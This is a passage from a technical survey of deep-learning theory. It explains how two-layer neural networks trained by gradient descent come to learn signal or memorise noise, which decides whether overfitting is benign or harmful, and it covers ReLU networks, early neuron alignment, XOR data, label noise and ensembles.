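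Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information*, applied the same decomposition to graph data. Each example is a node connected mostly to nodes with the same label. A graph convolution replaces each node's input with the average over the node and its neighbours, which leaves the signal nearly intact but shrinks the noise. They prove that the convolution widens the range in which the network learns the signal by a factor of about √D^(q−2), where D is the expected number of neighbours.

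This factor follows from the race in a simple case. Suppose the graph consists of separate groups of D examples, where the examples in a group are all connected to each other and share a label. The members of a group have the same averaged noise vector, which is shorter by a factor of √D. Each member pushes the neuron along this vector 1/D as strongly, but there are D members, so the growth constant does not change. The starting correlation falls by a factor of √D, which multiplies the escape time by √D^(q−2). With q = 3 and D = 16, the noise takes four times as long to escape. In the middle row of the table, it would escape at 2,667, after the signal.

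### The first stage: opening the gap

The race treats g as constant and ignores interference between noise vectors. To make it rigorous, Cao and colleagues split training into two stages. The first lasts until some coefficient reaches a constant size, which they set at 2. Until then the network's output is bounded, so every g_i that matters stays between two positive constants, and the coefficients do not depend on each other through the loss.

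When the signal wins, the proof of the first stage needs two times. One is a period during which the noise is sure to stay small. As long as every noise coefficient is at most half of σ0σ_p√d, the slopes σ′(w·ξ_i) have a fixed upper limit, so each step adds at most a fixed amount to any ρ_i. Multiplying this amount by the number of steps shows that the coefficients stay within the limit for a period of order

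nm/(η·σ0^(q−2)·(σ_p√d)^q)

The other is the time the signal needs. The largest correlation c with the signal satisfies

c(t+1) ≥ c(t) + K·c(t)^(q−1) ≥ (1 + K·c(0)^(q−2))·c(t)

for a constant K, so it grows at least exponentially. One neuron of each sign then reaches γ = 2 within a number of steps of order

m·log(6/(σ0‖μ‖))/(η·σ0^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q)

The ratio of the two times is n·SNR^q divided by logarithms and constants. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the signal takes at most half the period in which the noise stays small.

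When the network learns the noise faster than the signal, the proof reverses the roles of the two. It also has to show more, because the network must memorise each noise vector separately, whereas one neuron of each sign that has learned μ is enough for every example. For each example, the proof follows the neuron of the matching sign whose starting correlation with that example's noise is largest, and shows that its ρ_i reaches 2 before the signal correlations can double. The same neuron may be used for several examples. This argument requires the starting correlation to exceed the interference from other noise vectors, which explains the lower limit on σ0.

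*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, a 2025 paper on gradient descent with differential privacy (a method that limits how much any single example can affect the trained model), adopts this structure. In that paper, the noise reaches a chosen threshold κ after a time of order κ^(q−1)·nm/(η·σ0^(q−2)·(σ_p√d)^q), while the signal coefficients remain near their starting level.

### The second stage: fitting the data without closing the gap

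Once some examples have large margins, their loss derivatives shrink at different rates, and the simple growth equations no longer apply. The proof must still show that the training loss reaches any chosen value ε and that the losing coefficients stay small until then.

The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. The proof rules this out with a property of the network called homogeneity. Doubling all the weights multiplies every term max(0, w·x)^q by 2^q, and therefore the output as well. It follows that

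∇f(W)·W = q·f(W)

where W is the list of all the weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to them.

The proof then compares the weights with a fixed reference point W*. When the signal wins, W* consists of the starting weights plus a multiple of jμ in every neuron:

w* = w(0) + 2qm·log(2q/ε)·j·μ/‖μ‖²

After the first stage, every example activates a neuron that has learned the signal, and the slope of that neuron is at least q. Therefore y_i·∇f(x_i)·W* is at least q·log(2q/ε) for every example and every later step. At the random start, the slopes are close to zero and the inequality fails, so the argument needs the first stage.

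Write z_i for the margin of example i. By homogeneity, the inner product of the gradient of the loss L with W − W* is

∇L·(W − W*) = (1/n) Σ_i g_i·[y_i·∇f(x_i)·W* − q·z_i] ≥ (q/n) Σ_i g_i·[log(2q/ε) − z_i]

The logistic loss ℓ is a convex function of the margin, so g_i·(b − z_i) is at least ℓ(z_i) − ℓ(b) for any number b. Taking b = log(2q/ε), for which ℓ(b) is at most ε/(2q), shows that the right-hand side is at least q·L − ε/2. For a small enough learning rate, one step of gradient descent therefore gives

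‖W(t) − W*‖² − ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≥ η·[(2q−1)·L(W(t)) − ε]

Whenever the loss exceeds ε/(2q−1), a gradient step brings the weights closer to W*. The starting distance is of order m^(3/2)/‖μ‖, ignoring logarithms, so the loss can stay high for at most order m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) steps. When the network learns the noise faster than the signal, the same argument works with a W* built from the training noise vectors.

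The distance argument also keeps the gap open. The loss derivative g_i is never larger than the loss of example i, so the total push on the noise during the second stage is at most proportional to the sum of the losses over all steps, and the inequality above limits that sum. The slopes along the noise are tiny too, since they scale as (σ0σ_p√d)^(q−1). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise coefficients grow during the second stage by at most a fraction

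m²·n^(2/q)·(σ0σ_p√d)^(q−2)

of their earlier limit. With q = 3, ten neurons of each sign and 1,000 examples, m²·n^(2/3) is 10,000. The upper limit on σ0 keeps σ0σ_p√d at or below about 10⁻⁵, so the noise coefficients grow by at most about 10 per cent. With an ordinary ReLU, the slope would be 1 however small the correlation, and this part of the proof would fail.

### The two theorems

Under the conditions on the dimension and the starting weights, the following results hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d. "Large" and "small" mean larger or smaller by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

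| | n·SNR^q is large | n·SNR^q is small |
|---|---|---|
| Largest signal coefficient | at least a constant | at most of order σ0‖μ‖ |
| Noise coefficients | at most of order σ0σ_p√d | at least a constant, for some neuron, for every training example |
| Training loss | at most ε | at most ε |
| Test loss | at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | at least 0.1 |

The first column describes benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting.

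The factor 6 in the benign theorem comes from comparing a new input with a training example whose loss is at most the average. After training, the noise in either input has an inner product of at most one half with any neuron, except for a very small fraction of new inputs, which the term exp(−n²) accounts for. The noise therefore changes the margin by at most 1 between the two inputs. Lowering the margin by 1 multiplies e^(−z) by e, and converting between e^(−z) and the loss contributes at most another factor of 2. The product 2e is about 5.4, which is rounded up to 6.

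Since a misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, a test loss of 6ε limits the error rate to about 9ε, which is less than 1 per cent when ε = 0.001. General-purpose bounds on the gap between training and test loss typically shrink only like 1/√n, and Cao and colleagues point out that they are not useful when n is as small as a power of log d. The new bound is much tighter because the proof tracks what the neurons learn. The result also lies outside the kernel regime, because the weights can move by a distance that grows as a power of m.

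In the harmful theorem, with probability at least one half over a new input, the neurons of each sign contribute at most 1 to the output, so the margin is at most 1 and the loss is at least 0.31. The expected loss is therefore at least half of 0.31, which is above the theorem's bound of 0.1.

A network with a margin of 0.5 on every input would classify everything correctly and still have a loss of 0.47, so the theorem's constant test loss does not determine the error rate. The coefficients suggest that the error rate is close to chance. At an SNR of 0.05 with q = 3, the signal contributes about (σ0‖μ‖)³ to the output on a new input, and the noise contributes at least about (σ0σ_p√d)³, which is 8,000 times as much. The noise is independent of the label, so it makes the sign of the output nearly random. Kou and colleagues later bounded the error rate directly for ReLU networks.

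### Near the threshold

Neither theorem applies when n·SNR^q is close to 1. Cao and colleagues draw this region as a slim band between the two regimes. The band is narrow asymptotically because logarithms grow more slowly than any power of n, but it is very wide at practical sizes.

The appendices give the conditions with most of their constants. Take q = 3, 1,000 examples, ten neurons of each sign, a failure probability of 0.01 and a typical starting correlation of 10⁻⁵, and set the one unspecified constant in each condition to 1. The benign theorem then requires n·SNR³ to be at least about 3.5 million, which means an SNR above 15. The harmful theorem requires n·SNR³ to be at most about 1/13,000, which means an SNR below 0.004. The SNRs in all three rows of the table for the race fall between these two values.

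Much of this width comes from the method of proof. A factor of 4,096 in the benign condition comes from crude numerical bounds. A factor of about 13 is the logarithm of 6/(σ0‖μ‖), which appears only because the proof replaces the true growth of the signal with slower exponential growth. A further factor of 64 allows for the largest starting correlation among all neurons and examples, although few noise vectors start with one that large.

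The race alone suggests a narrower transition, but differences between the examples would blur it. With ten neurons of each sign, the largest starting correlation with a given noise vector lies between 0.8 and 2.3 standard deviations for 80 per cent of the examples. When q = 3, the escape time is inversely proportional to this correlation, so it varies by a factor of almost three across these examples. If the signal escapes in the middle of this range, the network has already memorised the noise of some examples. Those examples then have small loss derivatives and contribute less to growth along μ, which delays the signal's escape. Once the signal escapes, the remaining examples quickly reach large margins, and the network memorises their noise more slowly.

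A network that has learned both the signal and the noise may still generalise well, because memorised noise has little effect on new inputs. The proof doesn't establish this, since each theorem requires the network's alignment with one of them to stay near its starting level.

### Which step the guarantee covers

Both theorems guarantee that the training loss is at most ε at some step t up to a final step T, but not necessarily at T itself, because the distance argument bounds the average loss over the second stage. For the chosen T, this average is at most 3ε/(2q−1), so at least one step must have a loss below ε. When q = 3, the bound is 0.6ε, which implies that the loss is at most ε in at least 40 per cent of the second-stage steps.

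The proof does not show that the training loss falls at every step. With a small learning rate it usually does, and then the last step has the lowest loss. Either way, one can measure the training loss and keep the weights from the step where it was lowest. The benign bound then applies to those weights, because it holds at every step up to T where the training loss is at most 1. It limits the test loss to six times the training loss, plus exp(−n²).

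The lower bound on the test loss in the harmful overfitting theorem holds at every step up to T, so the network never learns the signal and then forgets it, and stopping early does not help.

The benign proof no longer bounds the noise coefficients after T, because it limits their growth through the sum of the losses, which may keep increasing. Choosing a smaller ε extends T in proportion to 1/ε. Kou and colleagues state a stronger guarantee for their ReLU network, with bounds on the test error that also hold at all later steps, up to a limit polynomial in 1/ε, d, n and m.

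### Is harmful overfitting realistic?

The harmful overfitting theorem predicts that a network trained on data with a weak signal fits its training data perfectly and fails on new data. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* argues that large networks rarely behave this way in practice. In experiments, memorising unusual training examples has sometimes even improved accuracy on new ones. The paper attributes the mismatch to the theorem's assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class.

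Suppose instead that the noise in each class varies mostly along that class's own set of directions. A neuron that memorises a training example from one class then points along directions in which other examples of the class also vary. The neuron's inner product with the noise in a new input from that class tends to be large, either positive or negative. The ReLU passes on only the positive values, so the neurons for the correct class produce a larger total output than those for other classes.

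For a ReLU network, the paper proves that test error can be small even when the signal is weak, but only for unusual inputs, meaning those whose noise causes an exceptionally strong response in the trained network. This guarantee depends on a second ratio, which compares how strongly the noise in a class overlaps with other noise in the same class and with noise in other classes, weighted by the number of training examples in each. Adding examples to one class can therefore worsen the bound for unusual inputs in another, because the network memorises more of the larger class's noise. Overfitting is still harmful when both this ratio and the signal are small.

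## ReLU networks: steady growth and early rotation

The proof by Cao and colleagues relies on amplification, which needs an activation exponent q above 2, but most practical networks use the ordinary ReLU, for which q = 1. If a ReLU network's output weights stay fixed, the signal and noise coefficients both grow steadily and keep a constant ratio. If the output weights train together with the first layer from tiny starting values, the neurons rotate towards a few directions before they grow.

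### Steady growth and a fixed ratio

Consider the patch model again, with fixed output weights, m neurons of each output sign and n training examples. In the signal-noise decomposition, each neuron has a signal coefficient γ and a noise coefficient ρ_i for each example. Suppose for now that every example has the same loss derivative g. A neuron with a positive output weight and a positive correlation with μ is active on the signal patches of the n/2 examples labelled +1. In one gradient step,

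γ rises by (ηg/(nm)) · (n/2) · ‖μ‖²

ρ_i rises by (ηg/(nm)) · σ_p²d, for each example labelled +1 whose noise activates the neuron

The first increase is ½·n·SNR² times the second. Neither increase depends on the current size of the correlations, so this ratio stays constant during training. With 100 examples and an SNR of 0.05, the signal coefficient stays at about an eighth of each noise coefficient. With q = 3, the signal correlation would barely have grown by the time the network memorised the noise.

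Neurons whose correlation with μ starts out negative stall near zero when q is above 2. With a ReLU, the slope stays at 1, so their correlation crosses zero and keeps growing on the examples that contain +μ. Every neuron therefore learns the signal, not only the few that started out well aligned with it.

Kou and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training. If the noise in an example with the matching label activates a neuron at the start, it continues to do so. Each neuron's signal coefficient therefore stays of the same order as SNR² times the sum of its noise coefficients. They call this the time-invariant coefficient ratio and use it to analyze all the neurons at once, instead of tracking only the largest correlation.

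### Fitting every example at the same pace

The calculation above assumed equal loss derivatives, which is hardest to justify when some labels are wrong. Kou and colleagues flip each label with probability p, so the change in γ is proportional to the sum of g over the clean examples minus the sum over the flipped ones. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and the loss derivatives of the flipped examples are nine times as large as those of the clean ones, the two sums cancel and the network stops learning the signal.

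The theorem rules this out by requiring d to be much larger than n‖μ‖²/σ_p², which makes n·SNR² small. The signal then contributes little to any training example's margin, which is close to that example's average noise coefficient whether its label is right or wrong. If two examples have large margins and the first margin is larger by 2, the first example's loss derivative is about e² ≈ 7 times smaller. Its margin therefore grows about seven times more slowly, and the second catches up. Kou and colleagues prove that no two margins differ by more than a constant, so the loss derivatives stay within a constant factor of each other. If p is small enough, the clean examples then always outweigh the flipped ones.

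They tested this with 20 examples in 100 dimensions, a signal of length 5, noise of standard deviation 1 and 10 per cent of labels flipped. The largest and smallest margins stayed within 6 of each other over 100 steps. This only weakly supports the argument, because a gap of 6 allows loss derivatives to differ by a factor of about 400, and n·SNR² was 5, which is not small. The test error still reached 10 per cent, the lowest possible when 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random.

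### The threshold for benign overfitting

Because all examples carry similar weight, the network's weights resemble a plain sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. A short calculation with this sum gives the threshold. The signals add up to nμ, and the inner product of nμ with the signal in a new input is n‖μ‖² in size. The noise vectors add up to a random vector. Each one has an inner product of about σ_p²√d with the noise in a new input, with a random sign, so n of them add up to about σ_p²√(nd). The signal wins if

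n‖μ‖² > σ_p²√(nd), or equivalently n‖μ‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d

Dividing both sides by σ_p⁴d turns this into n·d·SNR⁴ > 1. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions and all constants set to 1, an SNR of 0.032 is enough. At that SNR, n·SNR³, which would have to be large if q were 3, is only about 0.003.

The theorem of Kou and colleagues has the same form. Gradient descent reaches any chosen training loss, and

- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d));
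- if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ don't depend on n or d. No classifier can have an error below p, because a new example's label is wrong with probability p. Han and Huang call the constant gap between the two conditions a key difference from the theorems for q above 2, where the gap widens with logarithmic factors.

The exponential also follows from the sum. If the noise is perpendicular to μ, a linear classifier that uses the sum as its weight vector has a mean output √(nd)·SNR² standard deviations away from the decision boundary. Its error on correctly labelled inputs is the chance that a bell curve exceeds this number, which falls roughly like exp(−n·d·SNR⁴/2). For 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions:

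| SNR | Standard deviations from the boundary | Error of the summed classifier | n·SNR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 34% | 0.0008 |
| 0.032 | 1.0 | 15% | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.013 |

The ReLU network thus needs about as much data as this simple linear rule, up to constants, unlike a network with a power activation.

The lower bound on the error needs a different argument, since a sum of many ReLU outputs could cancel the noise. Let g(ξ) be the total contribution of the noise ξ to the output. When |g(ξ)| exceeds the signal's contribution, the sign of the output is unrelated to the true label, so the network is wrong at least half the time. Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, of length at most 0.06σ_p, such that for every ξ, |g| exceeds the signal's contribution at one or more of the points ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v. The probabilities of these four events therefore add up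 to at least 1. They are also nearly equal, because the noise distribution is symmetric and shifting it by such a short vector changes any probability by at most 0.03. Hence |g(ξ)| exceeds the signal's contribution with probability at least 0.22, and the network is wrong on at least 11 per cent of new inputs, which gives the extra 0.1 when p is small.

### Flipped labels under a stronger signal

The equal pace across examples depends on a weak signal. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* studies the same ReLU network when n·SNR² is a constant, so that signal and noise coefficients have similar sizes. The signal now matters for the margins, and it has opposite effects on the two kinds of example. Let γ and R be the signal coefficient and an example's noise coefficient, each averaged over the neurons of the relevant sign. The margin is about

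γ + R for a clean example, and R − γ for a flipped one

With time measured in units of 2nm/(ησ_p²d) steps, R grows at the rate g, and γ grows at the rate n·SNR²·[(1 − τ)g_clean − τ·g_flipped], where τ is the fraction of flipped labels. Every g starts at one half, so the margin of a flipped example falls at first if n·SNR² exceeds 1/(1 − 2τ), which is 1.25 when 10 per cent of labels are flipped. Below this value, the network starts fitting flipped examples at once, as in the setting of Kou and colleagues.

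With n·SNR² = 4 and 10 per cent of labels flipped, solving these equations numerically gives margins of 1.6 for clean examples and −0.3 for flipped ones after 1.5 units of time. At this point the network predicts the flipped examples' true labels instead of their training labels. But their loss derivatives are over three times as large as those of the clean examples. Their noise coefficients keep growing quickly while the growth of γ slows, and their margins turn positive after about 2.6 units. By time 4, the margins are 2.4 for clean examples and 0.4 for flipped ones.

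The paper proves that both stages occur. At the end of the first, the network classifies every clean example correctly and assigns every flipped example to its true class. Stopping there gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for a constant C′. At that point, every clean example has a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 and every flipped one has a loss above it. This explains why discarding high-loss examples early in training can remove wrong labels. Later, the training loss falls below any chosen value, and the noise coefficient exceeds the signal coefficient for a constant fraction of the examples, all of them flipped.

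The theorem also gives a lower bound on the final test error, equal to half the smaller of the two classes' flip probabilities. This differs from benign overfitting because each test input contains the noise vector of a randomly chosen training example plus some fresh noise. The setup imitates spurious features, such as backgrounds that recur in training and test images without determining the label. A test input that reuses the noise of a training example with a flipped label is often misclassified because the network has memorised that noise. The same memorisation may do little harm on entirely fresh noise in high dimensions.

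In a simulation with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions and n·SNR² = 20, accuracy on the flipped examples first dropped to zero and then rose. The researchers also trained a VGG network, a standard deep image classifier, on the aeroplane and car classes of CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped images first dropped and then gradually rose to 100 per cent, while its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. For some flipped images, the researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The important pixels traced wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41 and were scattered over the background at epochs 81 and 121. The accuracy curves support the order of the two stages in a deep network, but the pixel maps are only illustrations.

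### When both layers train

All of this assumed fixed output weights. Now let each neuron's output weight a train as well, in the network f(x) = Σ a·max(0, w·x), with very small steps and tiny starting weights. For one neuron, define

D = (1/n) Σ g_i · y_i · x_i, summed over the examples that activate the neuron

The gradient equations are then

dw/dt = a·D and da/dt = w·D

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, worked out what these imply. First, a² − ‖w‖² never changes, because both terms grow at the rate 2a(w·D). If |a| = ‖w‖ at the start, this remains true, and one can replace a by s‖w‖, where s is the sign of a. Writing w as its length times a unit vector u, the equations become

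d(log‖w‖)/dt = s·(D·u)

du/dt = s·(D − (D·u)u)

The length does not appear on the right-hand sides, so the direction turns at a rate independent of length, while the length grows exponentially. If the output weight is fixed instead, w moves along a straight line towards D, and its length eventually grows only linearly with time.

Suppose s = +1 and D stays constant, as it does while the output is close to zero and the neuron's set of active examples does not change. The angle θ between w and D then satisfies tan(θ/2) = tan(θ₀/2)·e^(−‖D‖t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. For a neuron that starts perpendicular to D with a length of 0.0001:

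| Time, in units of 1/‖D‖ | Angle to D | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 40° | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 6° | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.005° | 1.1 |

At time 3 the neuron has almost finished turning, but its contribution to the output, which is of order ‖w‖², is still about a millionth. Starting from even smaller weights would delay the growth but not the turning.

### Why only a few directions survive

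D depends on which examples activate the neuron, so it can change as the neuron turns. A neuron stops turning when it points along its own D if its output weight is positive, or directly away from D if the weight is negative. A neuron that no example activates stops moving and has no effect on the network's output at the training points. Maennel and colleagues call the directions where active neurons settle *extremal vectors*. These depend only on the data, and there is at most one for each possible set of active examples.

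They conclude that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the trained network converges to one of a finite number of functions, however many neurons it has. The last steps of their proof are informal. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons fitted five points whose values alternated between 1 and 0. It learned an irregular curve through the points from large starting weights, but joined them with straight lines from small ones.

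Groups of neurons also become important at different times, because a neuron's length grows exponentially at the rate ‖D‖ once it has turned. Suppose two groups start with length 10⁻⁴ and have ‖D‖ = 1 and 0.8. When the first reaches length 1, the second has reached only about 0.16. If both start at 10⁻⁸ instead, the second has reached only about 0.025. Training both layers together thus restores some of the competition that a ReLU with fixed output weights lacks. This competition is between directions with different ‖D‖, not between neurons that turn toward the same direction.

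*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a version for starting weights of a definite size. If the initialisation scale λ is below a threshold, almost every neuron is either inactive on all the data or closely aligned with an extremal vector after a time proportional to log(1/λ). The threshold depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. The theorem has a free parameter ε between 0 and 1/3. For λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.25, output weights grow at most 1,000-fold during this time, so the network's output is still negligible.

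The proof assumes that no neuron lingers at a direction that is only partly stable. It also excludes a small fraction of neurons that start almost opposite to the direction they should turn toward, since these can take arbitrarily long to turn. The number of extremal vectors matters most for the final network, but there is no general formula for it. Boursier and Flammarion report that the studies of training on specific data sets find one or two extremal vectors, except for one study that finds four.

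### When early alignment prevents learning

When neurons align with only a few directions, the learned function is simple, but the network can also be unable to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for regression on three points. In one example, the inputs are −0.95, 0 and 0.95, each with a second coordinate of 1 that acts as a bias, and the target values are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, one active on the left and middle points and the other only on the right point.

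Gradient descent from small starting weights doesn't find this solution. All three inputs have positive inner products with each other and all the targets are positive, so any neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on at least one point turns towards a direction in which all three points activate it. These neurons all align with the only extremal vector. They then act as a single neuron that is linear on the data. The best linear fit is a flat line at 0.7, which is too low by 0.3 at the sides and too high by 0.6 in the middle.

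A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the prediction in the middle, but any ReLU neuron active there is also active on at least one side, where it always does at least as much harm as it does good in the middle. A positive neuron active on only one side would help, but the early rotation has removed all of them. The theorem shows that the network ends at the least-squares line for any number of neurons, even in the limit of infinite width.

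This result is compatible with proofs that infinitely wide networks reach the lowest possible loss, because those proofs rely on neurons continuing to cover every direction. That condition holds for smooth activations or infinite data, but a ReLU network with a finite data set can lose this coverage. Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that some data sets with only positive targets reduce the network to one neuron as the starting weights approach zero. They expected that with realistic small weights, a few neurons would remain in other directions and grow later. The theorem shows that this doesn't happen when the starting weights are below a certain scale, which depends only on the data.

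Larger starting weights avoid the problem but move training towards the kernel regime, where the neurons hardly turn. Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate scale as a compromise. In the three-point example, the failure also disappears if some output weights start smaller than the length of w, because those weights can then change sign. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem covers only regression, and they leave open whether the same failure occurs in classification. They also point out that stopping at a simple function may not harm predictions on new data, since the network found the best fit available to a single neuron.

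### Tasks that no single direction solves

In the patch model, aligning with μ is enough, and a linear classifier can also do this. The XOR problem needs more than this. In one version, the inputs form four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The first two clusters have label +1 and the other two −1. An input and its opposite are equally likely and have the same label, so every linear classifier through the origin is right exactly half the time. Four ReLU neurons, one along each centre, solve the task by computing |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|.

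Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, proved that gradient descent finds these directions when the output weights are fixed. A random neuron starts with a cosine of about 1/√d with μ₁. For example, if d = 10,000, the cosine is 0.01, and the inputs in each cluster have standard deviation 0.01 in every direction, the neuron is active on about 84 per cent of the inputs near μ₁ but only 16 per cent of those near −μ₁. Both clusters have label +1, so their pushes would cancel if the two percentages were equal. Because they differ, a neuron with a positive output weight gets a net push along μ₁.

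This push grows with the cosine until it levels off. A cosine of 0.005 gives an imbalance of 38 percentage points, 0.01 gives 68, and 0.03 gives nearly the maximum of 100. Although a ReLU's slope is constant, it amplifies a weak alignment here because the spread within each cluster makes the share of active inputs rise smoothly with the cosine. If the starting weights are tiny and the learning rate is large enough, a single step raises the cosine from order 1/√d to a constant.

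Alignment with μ₁ isn't sufficient, because the same step can also give the neuron a component along μ₂. If the positive neurons pointed along ±(μ₁ + 100μ₂), they would respond mainly to the wrong clusters. Later steps prevent this by keeping the component along μ₂ within a fixed bound while the component along μ₁ keeps growing. When a positive neuron is active on the cluster at μ₂, that cluster's label of −1 pushes the neuron toward −μ₂, and when it is active on the cluster at −μ₂, the same label pushes it toward μ₂.

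After a constant number of steps, the network predicts the correct label for every training example, including those whose given label is wrong. Its test error exceeds the fraction of wrong labels by at most order 1/√n. A network of constant width is enough, and the data need not have more dimensions than examples. But the clusters must be tight, with a total spread well below the distance between their centres, whereas in the patch model the noise can be much longer than the signal. The proof also covers only the steps before the network fits the wrong labels. In a simulation with 15 per cent flipped labels, further training lowered test accuracy when there were many more examples than dimensions. With many more dimensions than examples, accuracy stayed at the best possible 85 per cent.

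Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, proved results for high-dimensional data when the network has fit every training example. Each input has an XOR signal in one patch and noise with a large norm in the other. For two perpendicular vectors a and b, the signal is ±(a + b) for label +1 and ±(a − b) for label −1. A positive neuron's starting correlation with a + b determines whether it grows along a + b or −(a + b), since both have label +1. Each group of neurons learns from about a quarter of the examples, which changes only the constants. The threshold again depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d. Test error is close to p above the threshold and exceeds p by at least a constant below it.

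This threshold also follows from their bounds on a trained neuron. Up to a shared logarithmic factor, the neuron's response to its signal is of order n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d), and its weight vector has length of order √n/(σ_p√d). The noise in a new input then produces a response of order √(n/d), which is smaller than the response to the signal when n‖μ‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d.

The result is less complete when the two signals point in similar directions, as they do when a and b have different lengths. Let θ be the angle between a + b and a − b. A positive neuron that is active on a + b is then often active on a − b too, and each a − b example pushes it back cos θ times as strongly as an a + b example pushes it forward. Loss derivatives can differ between examples by a factor of about 2, so the proof needs 2·cos θ < 1. For larger cosines, Meng and colleagues use another method and larger starting weights, and their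 conditions for benign and harmful overfitting no longer match.

Simulations by Meng and colleagues suggest that the threshold also holds outside the theorem's conditions. They varied n from 4 to 598 with d fixed at 200, cos θ = 0.8, 10 per cent flipped labels and 40 neurons of each sign. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², yet the lines of equal test accuracy were straight when plotted against n and σ_p⁴d/‖μ‖⁴, as the formula predicts. Meng and colleagues also suggest that for ‖μ‖ = σ_p, the network needs only slightly more than d examples, compared with more than d² for kernel methods on a related problem. They call this comparison informal, and their theorem can't support it, because its condition on d rules out having more examples than dimensions.

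## How the random starting weights decide which feature is learned

Amplification also acts when two features are equally useful. A network that learned both would make fewer mistakes, but the feature with the larger starting correlation grows first and removes most of the gradient that would make the other grow. Allen-Zhu and Li used this competition to explain the common observation that averaging the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random seeds gives higher accuracy than any of the networks alone.

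### Two features for each class

In the multi-view data model, each class has two features. Suppose the classes are cars, with wheels (v₁) and headlights (v₂), and cats, with ears (v₃) and eyes (v₄). In each class, 80 per cent of the images show both features, 10 per cent show only the first, and 10 per cent show only the second. Every image also contains a trace of one feature from the other class, with a weight of 0.1, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

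If a network learns wheels first, it then memorises the 10 per cent of car images that show only headlights, so it ends at 100 per cent training accuracy and 90 per cent test accuracy. With different starting weights, the network might learn headlights first. It would also reach 90 per cent test accuracy but misclassify different cars.

The general version has k classes and 2k perpendicular features of length 1. An input consists of k² patches, and each feature present fills only a few of them. A feature of another class appears with probability s/k, where s is small, and its total weight is at most 0.4 in inputs that show both features of their own class. The other patches are background, and each may contain up to k^(−1.5) of any feature. The smoothed ReLU suppresses these traces, but a linear classifier has to add up all the patches, so the traces can total √k, which for 100 classes is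 ten times the weight of a true feature.

### The largest of m random numbers

By the comparison lemma, one of a class's two features wins if its largest starting correlation with any of the class's m neurons, weighted by the feature's strength, exceeds the other's by a factor of 1 + 1/log²m. The winning set contains the winning feature of each class. Given the feature strengths in the training data, the starting weights determine this set before the first gradient step.

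Each starting correlation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ0. The chance that one exceeds xσ0 falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the largest among m neurons is near xσ0 for the x at which this chance equals 1/m, which gives x ≈ √(2·log m). Near that point, raising x by 1/x divides the chance by about e. The gaps between the top few correlations are therefore about σ0/x, and the largest exceeds the second largest by a fraction of about 1/x² ≈ 1/(2·log m).

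These are limits for large m. The table gives more exact averages, with the lead as a percentage of the largest value. The last column assumes an activation exponent of 4 and one feature 19 per cent stronger than the other.

| Neurons per class | Largest starting correlation, in units of σ0 | Lead over the runner-up | Chance that the weaker feature escapes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 35% | 27% |
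| 100 | 2.5 | 14% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 0.15% |

With q = 4, even if the leading neuron starts only 9 per cent ahead, the runner-up's correlation has grown to only about 2.4 times its starting value when the leader escapes. At first, then, one neuron or a few do most of the learning for each class. The proof allows for more, since up to about log⁵k neurons per class could start close enough to the leader to grow.

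Which feature wins depends on two separate maxima, one for each feature. If the features are equally strong, each wins about half the time. With 1,000 neurons per class, the two maxima are within the required 2 per cent of each other for about one class in eight, and the lemma does not determine a winner for those classes. This share shrinks only like 1/log m, so the theorem's claim that almost every class has a winner applies only to very large networks.

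A small difference in strength can greatly change which feature is likely to be learned. With q = 4, a feature that is 19 per cent stronger grows with twice the constant, so the weaker one is learned only if its largest starting alignment with any neuron is 1.41 times the stronger one's. In a wide network, these largest alignments vary little from one random start to the next, so such a lead is rare. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature's chance falls no faster than a power of the width m. Their theorem about ensembles therefore uses networks whose width is only a power of log k, so a modest number of networks will include some that learned the weaker feature.

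### What the theorems guarantee

ν is the share of inputs that show mainly one feature of their class. The theorems assume that ν shrinks as a power of k, and they hold with high probability when k is large. As an illustration, the last column applies the same multiples to the share in the example.

| Model | Test error as a multiple of ν | Test error if ν = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49 to 0.51 | about 10% |
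| Average of several independently trained networks | at most 0.001 | at most 0.02% |
| One network trained to match that average | at most 0.001 | at most 0.02% |
| One network trained further to match another single network | at most 0.26 | at most 5.2% |

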